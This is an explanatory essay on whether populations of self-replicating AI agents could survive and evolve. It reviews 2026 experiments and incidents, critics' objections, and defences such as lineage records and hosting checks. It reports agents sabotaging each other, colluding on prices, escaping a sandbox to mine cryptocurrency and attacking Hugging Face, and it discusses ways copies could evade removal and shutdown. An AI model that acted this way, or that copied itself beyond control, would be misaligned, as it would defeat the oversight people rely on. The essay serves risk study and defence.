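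Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little of their budget left. Exact copies can evolve to make sacrifices for each other, as Hamilton's rule predicts, but these agents had no ancestors that had gained from such sacrifices. METR found that they joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". That inclination doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent was fighting for its own survival.

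The habit of communicating may have started in training. OpenAI says that a message board emerged as it trained several research models in May and June, and Forlini (2026) reports that the company traced the breach back to 7 May. If training rewarded using such boards, later agents could have inherited the habit through the model's weights rather than evolving it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

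### Competition without evolution

Agents can fight over a computer without evolving. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Its researchers told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others.

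All the models Anthropic tested quickly treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction. They stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code. Some of the sabotage involved self-copying programs. These were tools the agents had written, so their spread did not create more Claude agents.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent first won by force and then undid its actions. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to resolve the conflict.

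The three agents competed because their instructions conflicted. If all three had received the same target language, they would have had little reason to compete. They were instances of the same model, and the researchers started three new ones for each run, so winning did not give an agent any offspring. An evolved tendency to seize control would be harder to remove, because it could persist when the instructions changed.

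Agents can also use up a shared resource without trying to harm each other. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic warns that such shortages can be sudden and severe because agents based on the same model tend to act alike.

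But similar agents don't always compete. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched each other's prices by watching the public listings. Agents that earned their own running costs might therefore keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. In an evolving population, though, a variant that charged less could win more customers and pay for more copies of itself.

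| Case | Copying | Heritable variation | Differences in spread | Independence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun | Yes, by the project's software | Part of the design, but no useful change reported | Yes, probably due mostly to publicity and luck | No. Speculators paid, and developers wrote the defences |
| OpenClaw and Moltbook | Agents shared instructions, but no self-copying shown | Possible in files and posts | Not measured | Partial. People set up the agents and owned the site |
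| Spiral personas | Yes, by users | Likely in the seeds | Likely, but not measured | No. Users did the copying and OpenAI ran the main model |
| Hugging Face incident | Notes and tools, but no agents reported | Notes and tools differed, but agents had no offspring | Some tools spread, but nobody compared versions | Partial. Agents chose the attack, but OpenAI launched and ran them |
| Anthropic's test | Programs the agents wrote, but not agents | None shown | Not tested | No. Researchers set the tasks and started each run |

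## Why do many researchers doubt that current systems could sustain it?

None of the agents described so far kept a population going without people to pay for it or run the machines. On the open internet, agents would have to replace every copy that somebody deletes or that runs out of money, and keep doing so long enough for selection to matter. Security specialists and AI researchers have mostly questioned whether agents could spread, and have rarely mentioned evolution. But their doubts apply to evolution too, because a population that dies out can't evolve.

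### How long a copy has to last

The reproduction number depends on how fast a copy makes others and how long it lasts:

R = b × L

Here b is the number of successful copies that one copy makes per day, and L is the average number of days it survives. The population grows only if R is greater than one.

Suppose, for illustration, that copying alone would double the population every two days. Then b is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 copies a day, and a copy takes about 2.9 days to make another. This is longer than the doubling time because the new copies start making copies too. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 copies if each faced the same daily risk of removal and they never ran short of machines.

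| Average survival | Reproduction number | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.7 | 10 |
| 2.9 days | 1.0 | About 1,000 |
| 5 days | 1.7 | About 81,000 |
| 10 days | 3.5 | About 1.6 million |

Three extra days of survival make the difference between near-extinction and 80-fold growth. People who agree about what AI agents can do could therefore make opposite forecasts if they disagree slightly about how quickly defenders respond.

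The Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a population on cheap household devices to have "a doubling time of days". If that estimate leaves out removals, copies would have to survive for about 1.44 times the doubling time, or about ten days if the population doubles in a week. If the estimate already allows for removals, it describes a population that has passed the threshold. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) likewise reports that the network could keep growing if hijacked devices infected enough other machines. Nobody has a good value for L because the replication experiments did not measure how long copies survive while people try to remove them.

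Doubling in days is slow for malware. The Blaster worm doubled every nine minutes at first. At two days per doubling, with no removals, one copy would take 20 days to become a thousand and 40 days to become a million. If defenders noticed the spread, they would have weeks to react.

A line founded by a single copy can also die out by chance, even when R is above one. Under the same assumptions, the probability of this is 1 / R, or about 58% with an average survival of five days. One escaped agent would therefore probably fail, but if ten escaped separately, the chance that at least one line lasted would be over 99%.

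### Large models are conspicuous and expensive

The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly thinks a large model's file size would give it away. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he points out that an intruder would make a lot of noise by sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because it needs too many resources.

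Transfer time is a smaller problem than the attention a transfer attracts. The 119-gigabyte file that would take 26 hours to send on a slow home connection takes only about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre. An agent can also download public weights, as some of Palisade Research's agents did, instead of sending the file from one victim to the next. A company that already works with AI models might not find such a download unusual.

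Each copy of an agent costs money to run for as long as it exists. If one data-centre chip rents for $2 an hour, an agent that needs one chip must obtain $48 a day, and an agent that needs eight must obtain $384. A thousand of the larger agents would need about $140 million a year, before paying for any new copies.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, says a swarm of AI agents differs fundamentally from older malware because it needs models and computing power, while a traditional botnet runs on hijacked devices at little continuing cost. He calls this need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

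Agents are less constrained if they also steal their computing power. The test worm that Guan and colleagues built ran its model on machines it had captured, so it paid no rent. But a copy that steals computing power will probably be shut down sooner. Someone losing $384 worth of computing a day has good reason to investigate, whereas the owner of a hijacked television box may never notice. The machines where a copy could hide longest tend to be too weak to run a large model.

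John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) that the most capable current models need massive data centres, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This is a strong objection to the idea that the largest models could form a wild population. Thickstun also said that fears of a takeover would seem more realistic if there were evidence that such models could replicate on other systems. Palisade had published such evidence for smaller models four months earlier, in May 2026, reporting that a 27-billion-parameter model had copied itself along a chain of four rented machines.

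*Root Cause*, a sceptical blog post, concludes that an agent doing harmless work, such as posing as an online influencer, might earn enough to pay for fine-tuning (a little extra training for a narrow purpose) but not for training new models. That would limit how much a population of agents could improve itself. It wouldn't stop the population from persisting, because agents could copy open-weight models that companies had already paid to train, and switch to better ones when companies released them.

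### Small models make mistakes in long tasks

A small model is easier to move and can run on cheaper machines, but it has to complete many steps without a serious error. In the Fudan University tests, installing a model sometimes took more than 30 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 30 steps in a row only 4% of the time. At 95% per step it would succeed 21% of the time, and at 99% it would succeed 74% of the time.

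Real agents do somewhat better than this because they can often notice a mistake and try again. But the arithmetic still helps explain why the small models Zhou and Freeman tested struggled with the whole sequence.

The same arithmetic is the main reason these failures are not very reassuring. Suppose a copy gets four attempts to install itself elsewhere before somebody removes it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, it makes 0.86 new copies on average and the population shrinks. At 99%, it makes almost three. An improvement that looks minor on a test of single steps could therefore turn a shrinking population into a fast-growing one.

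Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2, the much larger model that completed their simplified test, by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They also describe their test result as an upper bound on real-world success, because the simulated devices had an open port that required no login. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 could complete the simplified test, but every password or other protection on a real device would add steps at which it could fail.

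Cheap hardware can also be slow. A model running at the speed of Anthropic's 15 television boxes would need nearly 11 hours just to write out 30 steps if each required 500 tokens.

The model was also split across the boxes, so losing one box could stop the whole group unless another box held the same part. If each box dropped out once a month on average because its owner unplugged or reset it, a group of 15 would lose one every two days. Setting up a model of that size on such hardware took 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz, so the group would probably lose at least one box before it finished making a copy. A worm could keep spare boxes, but it would then have to capture even more devices for each new copy.

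### Companies can cut off rented models

A personality self-replicator, which copies only its text files, avoids most of these difficulties and can use a far better model than any television box could run. But it depends on a company that can monitor it and close its account, which is why Lee calls commercial models a chokepoint.

This dependence puts a population at more risk than its reproduction number reflects, because the formula treats each removal as a separate event. If 10,000 agents use one company's model and the company learns to recognise their requests, it can stop all of them at once, even if each had been making three copies of itself.

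Agents could reduce this risk by using models from several companies or by switching to an open-weight model. Sabin cites Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who says that malicious human users have switched to open models in a number of cases after Claude's safeguards hindered them. An agent whose personality is stored in text files could do the same, though it would probably become less capable and would have to find computing power.

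Replicators might also run on stolen accounts. In The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic suggests that later replicators might become good at stealing API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid model. The victim would be billed for the usage, and the copy would last only until the victim noticed the charges, so a population would need a steady supply of new keys.

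Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, describes an agent that moves to a different cloud provider to escape the company that made it. Either the agent pays for the service itself or the people paying don't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he told Ortutay. The original developer would indeed be unable to shut the agent down, but the new provider could, and so could the owner of a hijacked machine. The agent would be safe only while none of them knew about it, or while those who knew didn't want to stop it.

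### Removal is uneven

Defenders clean some machines more slowly than others. Ortutay notes that a company such as Google could strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals, water systems and small firms can take years to repair their software. A population of agents could survive on neglected machines even if defenders removed most copies almost at once.

If copies spread at the same rate as before, but 90% land on machines where they last one day and 10% land on neglected machines where they last 60, the average survival is 6.9 days. The reproduction number is then about 2.4, so the population grows. Once copies occupy nearly all the neglected machines, new ones can land only where they last a day, and their reproduction number falls to 0.35. The population would then level off at roughly the number of neglected machines.

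A population of AI agents confined to neglected machines might last for years. It would still fall far short of taking over the internet, the possibility that much of the public argument is about.

Zhou and Freeman stress that nobody could shut down such a replicator from one central point. That makes removal laborious but not impossible, since administrators have always had to clean up ordinary worms machine by machine. An agent's ability to change methods would be harder to deal with. Guan and colleagues note that repairs could halt earlier worms. But if an agent can devise a new attack for each machine, a repair closes one route while others stay open, so it slows copying less.

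### Identical copies and slow selection

Even a population that lasted might not evolve much, because most of its agents would start out as exact copies.

Anthropic's worst case is more varied, with a swarm of different models on different hardware using several methods of replication. Selection could act on these differences, since some combinations would leave more copies than others. But if people had put the swarm together, selection would have no variation left to act on once the best combination had taken over, unless the agents also changed themselves.

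They might do so through their notes, which raised a small model's success rate from 45% to 84% in Anthropic's test. Suppose one line of agents had such notes, its rivals did not, and the number of surviving copies rose in proportion to the success rate. That line would grow from 1% of the population to half in about seven generations. The test did not measure this, and if every line had equally good notes, none would gain on the others.

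Traits with smaller advantages take longer to spread. A trait with a 10% advantage would take about 96 days to go from 1% of the population to half if generations last two days, and 11 months if they last a week. These generation times are illustrative, although they are in the range that "a doubling time of days" implies.

Selection of this kind could not finish while the population was growing freely. A population that started with one agent and doubled every two days for 96 days would contain about 280 trillion agents, far more than the number of computers in the world. The agents would run out of machines before then, and most of the selection would have to happen after they did.

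Evolution on neglected machines could then become very slow. If a copy holds a machine for 60 days and no other copy can displace it, a new copy gets a machine only when an old one disappears. At that rate, 48 generations would take almost eight years. The conditions that best help a population survive would therefore slow its evolution, unless agents evicted each other from machines, as rival versions of Mirai did.

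If copies survived for two days on average, a declining population of 10,000 would shrink to about one after 60 days, long before a 10% advantage could spread. A single large improvement could still rescue it. If one copy found a way to survive for four days on average and could pass it on, its reproduction number would be about 1.4, and it would have a 28% chance of founding a lasting line. The shortage of generations is therefore a good argument against gradual improvement, but a weaker one against improvement by agents that can make large, useful changes to themselves in one step.

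### From METR's analysis to the 2026 experiments

METR (2024) reached a less reassuring conclusion about "rogue" replication, its term for replication by AI agents that no person or organisation controls. Its researchers saw no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying until they could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people. They had first thought that agents might struggle to earn enough to get more hardware, but changed their minds after finding many areas in which even fairly weak agents might make money.

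The absence of a decisive barrier does not mean that agents will sustain a growing population, because obstacles that an agent could overcome separately might together keep the reproduction number below one. Agents' ability to earn a steady income also remains largely untested. The Spore.fun agents raised money from speculators, which is not a dependable source of income. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. An agent that takes computing power in this way has solved part of the problem, but it is still far from supporting itself and a growing number of copies.

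In 2025, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute saw no credible threat of self-replication yet from the five leading models they had tested. In their test of recursive replication, an agent had to deploy copies of itself across a network, and each copy had to be able to do the same.

Experiments in 2026 made part of that judgement out of date. Palisade's chain and Guan and colleagues' worm both went through several generations on weakly defended machines. One of the institute's harder tests, stealing model weights, is also less relevant for open-weight models, because anyone can download them. But the institute also found that models were poor at setting up copies that kept running, and the later experiments did little to test whether agents could do this while defenders tried to stop them.

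Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, drew a much stronger conclusion from his group's results. According to Futurism, he told The Guardian that people might soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Thousands of copies would be harder to remove than one, but they would eventually disappear unless the AI kept making new ones. In the example with a two-day survival time, 99% would be gone within a month.

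### Amodei's warning and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September 2026, warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sabin writes that Amodei gave few details of how this would happen and seemed to be extrapolating from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents could find and exploit weaknesses in real systems, but OpenAI supplied their computing power, so the attack is better evidence that agents can break into systems than that they can sustain a botnet.

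Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that its proponents had not explained how it would actually come about. Dhamani's objection is to a takeover of the whole internet, so it leaves open whether a few thousand copies could persist, which would be enough for evolution to begin.

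A swarm could do great damage without taking over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Damage on that scale might not require replication. In 2024, a faulty update from one security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals without any self-replication. So part of Amodei's warning could come true without a self-sustaining population of agents.

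Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, spoke to Ortutay about a different question, why the agents in the summer's incidents behaved as they did. He said they had done what their training taught them, communicated because they had been rewarded for it, and escaped from a test environment with extremely lax security. His account is a good reason not to treat the incidents as signs of a drive to survive. It is a weaker reason to doubt that agents could spread, since many computers on the internet have lax security too.

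Anthropic's October post, written partly to explain how a botnet like Amodei's might arise, drew a second round of criticism. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News (*Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, 2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. He called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". His remark about televisions applies to the experiment with 15 boxes, which tested whether a model could run on such hardware and involved no copying. It does not address the separate test in which GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to eight simulated devices.

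Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, challenged that test. According to the Dispute Index, he argued that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had set them up to succeed. The first two criticisms are largely fair, because GLM-5.2 installed a different model in the first step and the devices were open to anyone. Michael Bailey's objection to the word "self-replicating", which Bonifacic reported, concerns the same step. Neither Kurtzer's criticism nor Bailey's explains why a small model that could do GLM-5.2's part of the work could not copy its own weights to the devices.

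Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Global News that the likelihood of a population of agents spreading on its own is unknown, neither zero nor a certainty. She thought the possibility worth considering after three months of incidents with rogue agents, but read Anthropic's post as more of a hypothetical than a prediction. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that could improvise its attacks and needed no central service might have no single point where defenders could shut it down.

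Journalists chose whom to ask, so these comments can't show what share of researchers holds each view. The people quoted mostly discussed whether agents can copy themselves, spread or do damage. Hardly any of them said whether the copies would vary and undergo selection, so someone who expects a large AI botnet soon might not expect it to evolve.

Watkins thinks criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than a powerful model roaming the internet. But criminals could also start a wild population. They would pay for the first machines and choose agents that were good at avoiding removal, then might lose interest or get arrested while some copies were still running.

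The forecasts on both sides will soon be easier to check. Zhou and Freeman's projection for small models runs to the end of 2026, and Amodei's forecast period ends in September 2027. Anthropic expects slow replicators to appear before faster ones that can enter better-protected machines. If that order is right, the first serious evidence against the sceptics would be a modest number of agents surviving for months on neglected devices despite attempts to remove them.

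## What could keep such a population from starting or growing?

People could stop a population of AI agents from evolving to serve itself by removing any one of four things: copying, inherited differences, selection for self-serving behaviour, or machines to run on. To counter the first three, Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. Hosting companies, device makers and the police can do most to keep the agents off machines.

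### Control over copying

According to The Brighter Side of News, the evolvable AI paper calls for a person to approve any step by which an AI deploys or hosts itself. The paper also calls for licensing, staged releases, audits and channels for people to step in and override the AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says the most important safeguard is to keep AI reproduction under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

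A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can come fairly close to preventing an agent from copying them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, constant monitoring and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased weights. An agent would have to get past several of these protections to copy its own weights, although it could still copy its text files.

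People can already copy open-weight models in ways no one can fully control. Taking a model off a website doesn't delete the copies that people have downloaded. A developer can train a model to refuse to replicate, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Staged release helps only while the developer can still withhold the weights. A licensing authority would need the cooperation of nearly every country where people develop strong models, since a single public release would let people in other countries copy the model too.

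A model stored on a disk doesn't compete for resources until somebody runs it. Running it takes a processor and electricity, and somebody owns every machine that provides them. Even after a model becomes public, people can still influence where agents run and for how long. That may be enough to stop a population of agents, because it dies out if its reproduction number stays below one and nobody adds new agents.

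*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that unauthorised copies can accumulate even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, provided that a growing authorised population keeps producing more of them. If the supply is steady, their number levels off. For example, if ten copies escape in each generation and each leaves 0.8 successors on average, the unauthorised population settles at 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50. If 1,000 escape in each generation, it settles at 5,000. Preventing escapes is therefore worthwhile even when defenders are good at removing escaped copies.

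### Self-replication in company safety rules

AI companies could treat the ability to self-replicate as a reason to hold a model back or guard it more closely. Anthropic once did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The 2023 version tied stricter safeguards to "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" (quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). The October 2024 version had two key thresholds. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the first as AI that can do complex AI research independently. The second concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

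Anthropic's (2026) change log, which runs to May 2026, mentions thresholds in the same two areas and none for self-replication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, after the log ends. Self-replication appears to be no longer among the main thresholds, although a change log may not mention every provision. Anthropic still studies the ability, as its October experiments show.

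OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category, a lower status than the tracked categories, because it could lead to severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI was still working on ways to test for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a company can't rely on defending only against dangers it can describe in detail, and he considers this especially true of autonomous replication.

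OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has three tiers for loss of control, none of which mentions self-replication. The closest match is an example in the top tier of a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But that tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and an agent could spread across neglected machines with far less ability. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself.

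Other thresholds cover part of the gap. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its Astra model. Safeguards against hacking would also hinder an agent that has to break into machines, but would do less to stop one that rents them.

A company that restored a self-replication threshold would have to decide where to set it. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it said that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. Self-replication would be no easier to judge. For example, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded a third of the time on Palisade's weakly defended servers, but its success rate might fall close to zero against a well-run company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules also don't apply to Qwen.

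### Records of what copies inherit

Müller and colleagues suggest treating model variants as genetic material, which means recording where adapters and merged models came from and reviewing them before use. Rana and Singh, in their July 2026 letter, would go further and require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models (which score a model's output during training) and deployment settings.

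If a developer found a dangerous instruction in one agent's memory, it could use such records to find and withdraw every agent that had inherited the instruction. Rana and Singh also want variants to carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke, which would let hosting companies refuse to run variants whose signatures had been revoked.

An agent outside human control wouldn't keep records of its own descendants. Records made before it escaped would still help investigators work out which version had escaped and what else might share its flaw. Compulsory record-keeping would be hard to enforce on the millions of people who modify open-weight models at home, and Rana and Singh sensibly limit the requirement to high-impact systems.

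### Five properties of a coding agent

Rana and Singh's main proposal is an "evolvability risk assessment". They argue that current rules cover a model's intended use, abilities, transparency and security, so they can miss the point at which a system becomes a population of lasting, changeable agents that selection can act on. An assessor would check for five properties.

A hypothetical coding agent fixes bugs for a software company. It works in an isolated copy of the company's project, can start helper agents, and keeps notes that it reads at the beginning of each session. It can browse the web but has no way to pay for anything.

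| Property | What the coding agent has | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of new instances | It starts helpers, which stop when the task ends | It can start agents that keep running on other machines |
| Persistent inheritance | Its notes and tools carry over to later sessions | Different agents pass different notes to their own successors |
| Mechanisms of variation | It can rewrite its notes and write new tools | It can also change its model or the program that starts new agents |
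| Selection pressure | Developers keep the notes and settings that work best | Success automatically gives an agent more successors |
| Access to the environment | It has a command line and a browser | It has a cloud account and money to spend |

This ordinary agent has at least a mild form of every property. A regulator who only counted properties would have to worry about most coding agents in use. Rana and Singh avoid this problem in principle by asking whether the properties form a "functional evolutionary loop". In this example the properties don't form one, because the helpers leave no successors and better notes don't produce more agents.

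A few design changes would let such agents evolve. Suppose the company ran 100 of them with separate notes, and a program automatically started new agents from the notes of those that had fixed the most bugs. This would be breeding, and the company could stop it by switching off the program. If the agents could also rent servers and start copies of themselves there, switching off the program might no longer stop them.

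Rana and Singh's proposed release conditions would block that last change. They include bans on agents acquiring cloud computing autonomously or deploying themselves unsupervised, and requirements for isolated test environments, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Most of these conditions restrict what an agent is allowed to do, and an inspector can check an agent's permissions more easily than measure its abilities. The letter is less helpful on selection, because Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but don't suggest how strong selection would have to be before a regulator stepped in.

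### Changing what selection rewards

Müller and colleagues also want routine tests to put deceptive agents at a disadvantage. Even an imperfect test can do this. If deceptive agents leave 1.2 copies for every one that honest agents leave, catching and removing one in six of them each generation cancels their advantage, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, and removing more leaves them with fewer copies than honest agents.

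This assumes that every deceptive agent is equally likely to fail. If some are better at passing the tests, they will become more common among the deceptive agents that remain. Developers can change the tests and keep some tests out of training, but they could still miss the rare failures that worry Müller and colleagues.

Tests like these also need someone who can reject the agents that fail. For agents that earn money on the open market, the law could instead make cheating less profitable. If owners had to compensate the strangers their agents cheated, cheating would bring in less money to pay for copies. Hosting and payment companies could also require each agent to have a registered owner who is liable for it. Operating without one would then be harder and more expensive, so selection would favour agents that kept a liable owner. That advantage would disappear wherever hijacked machines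 were cheaper than legitimate ones.

### Accounts and household devices

Hosting companies could require bank-style identity checks before anyone rents a server. The models in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests failed such checks, though newer models might pass.

An identity check also doesn't help if an agent uses its owner's account, because the owner has already passed it. Spending limits and requiring the owner to approve each new server would cover that case. The checks would burden honest customers, particularly people without standard documents. Providers could reduce this burden by checking only customers who rent expensive chips or many servers, but an agent that consists of text files needs neither.

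The companies that supply models can close accounts too, and payment companies can cut off funds. Hosting companies could look for servers that make a constant stream of requests to AI models. Plenty of legitimate software does the same, so this pattern alone would only justify contacting the customer.

Household devices such as televisions need different protection because nobody checks their identity. Manufacturers can ship devices without the open access that made Anthropic's simulated devices easy to reach. Britain has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since 2024. Such rules do little for devices already in people's homes, which may stay there for a decade.

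Repairing a device is more useful than cleaning it, because the same worm can infect a cleaned device again. Deutsche Telekom protected whole groups of machines from Mirai at once by repairing its customers' routers, without having to find each infection.

### What takedowns achieve

Police have had some success against botnets by seizing the servers that control them. In 2021, authorities in eight countries acted together against Emotet, one of the most damaging botnets of its time. They seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

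A takedown like this can give defenders time to repair machines and warn their owners. It would work best against agents that depend on one company's model or on a shared server. A worm like Guan and colleagues' would have no central server for police to seize. Arrests would also be less effective once agents could continue without the people who released them. Agents that survived a takedown could start rebuilding at once, whereas an ordinary botnet needs its operators to rebuild it.

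A quick response matters more against such agents than against a botnet that only people can improve. If copies double every two days, defenders who respond two weeks late face 128 times as many copies. Hosting companies, internet providers and police forces should agree beforehand who may disconnect what, and how they will share evidence across borders.

### Whether removal only produces better evaders

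Partial control selects for agents that evade it, which is why Müller and colleagues want control to be perfect. But several partial measures together can cause even those agents to be lost faster than they reproduce.

In the earlier example where copies lasted five days, each made about 1.7 new copies. If repairs to vulnerable machines cut the rate of copying by 40%, the reproduction number falls to 1.04, and the population still grows. Faster removal that cuts survival time by 40% has the same effect. If defenders do both, the number falls to 0.62 and the population shrinks by more than a third each generation, even though neither measure is close to complete.

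Using different kinds of defences helps for a similar reason. A trick that gets a copy past one hosting company's checks doesn't help it when a model supplier closes its account. If each of two defences misses one copy in ten, for unrelated reasons, only one in 100 gets past both. The benefit is much smaller if the same trait defeats both defences, or if a language model can find a way around each one as it appears.

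The defences should also operate at the same time. Cadotte gives a mathematical example in which either of two sets of controls would wipe out a population if kept in place, but alternating between them lets the population double every generation, because each switch spares the copies that the previous controls were about to eliminate. A month of strict checks on rented servers followed by a month of repairs to household devices could have a milder version of this effect if agents could move between the two.

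Defenders can use AI too, and OpenAI says that more capable models can strengthen cyberdefence as well as attacks. Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They can inspect their own machines from the inside, use the largest models in data centres, and test a repair before installing it. An agent hiding on a television box must use a small model or risk attracting attention by calling a larger one. These advantages are weakest on neglected machines, where an AI may find a flaw in minutes but nobody has time to install the repair.

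Defensive agents are safer if they run only where a machine's owner or internet provider has installed them, even though this leaves some neglected machines unprotected. Agents that spread by themselves, as the Welchia worm did, could reach those machines, but they would also be self-copying programs on other people's computers. If their copies could rewrite themselves, selection would favour the ones that spread best, whether or not they still repaired anything.
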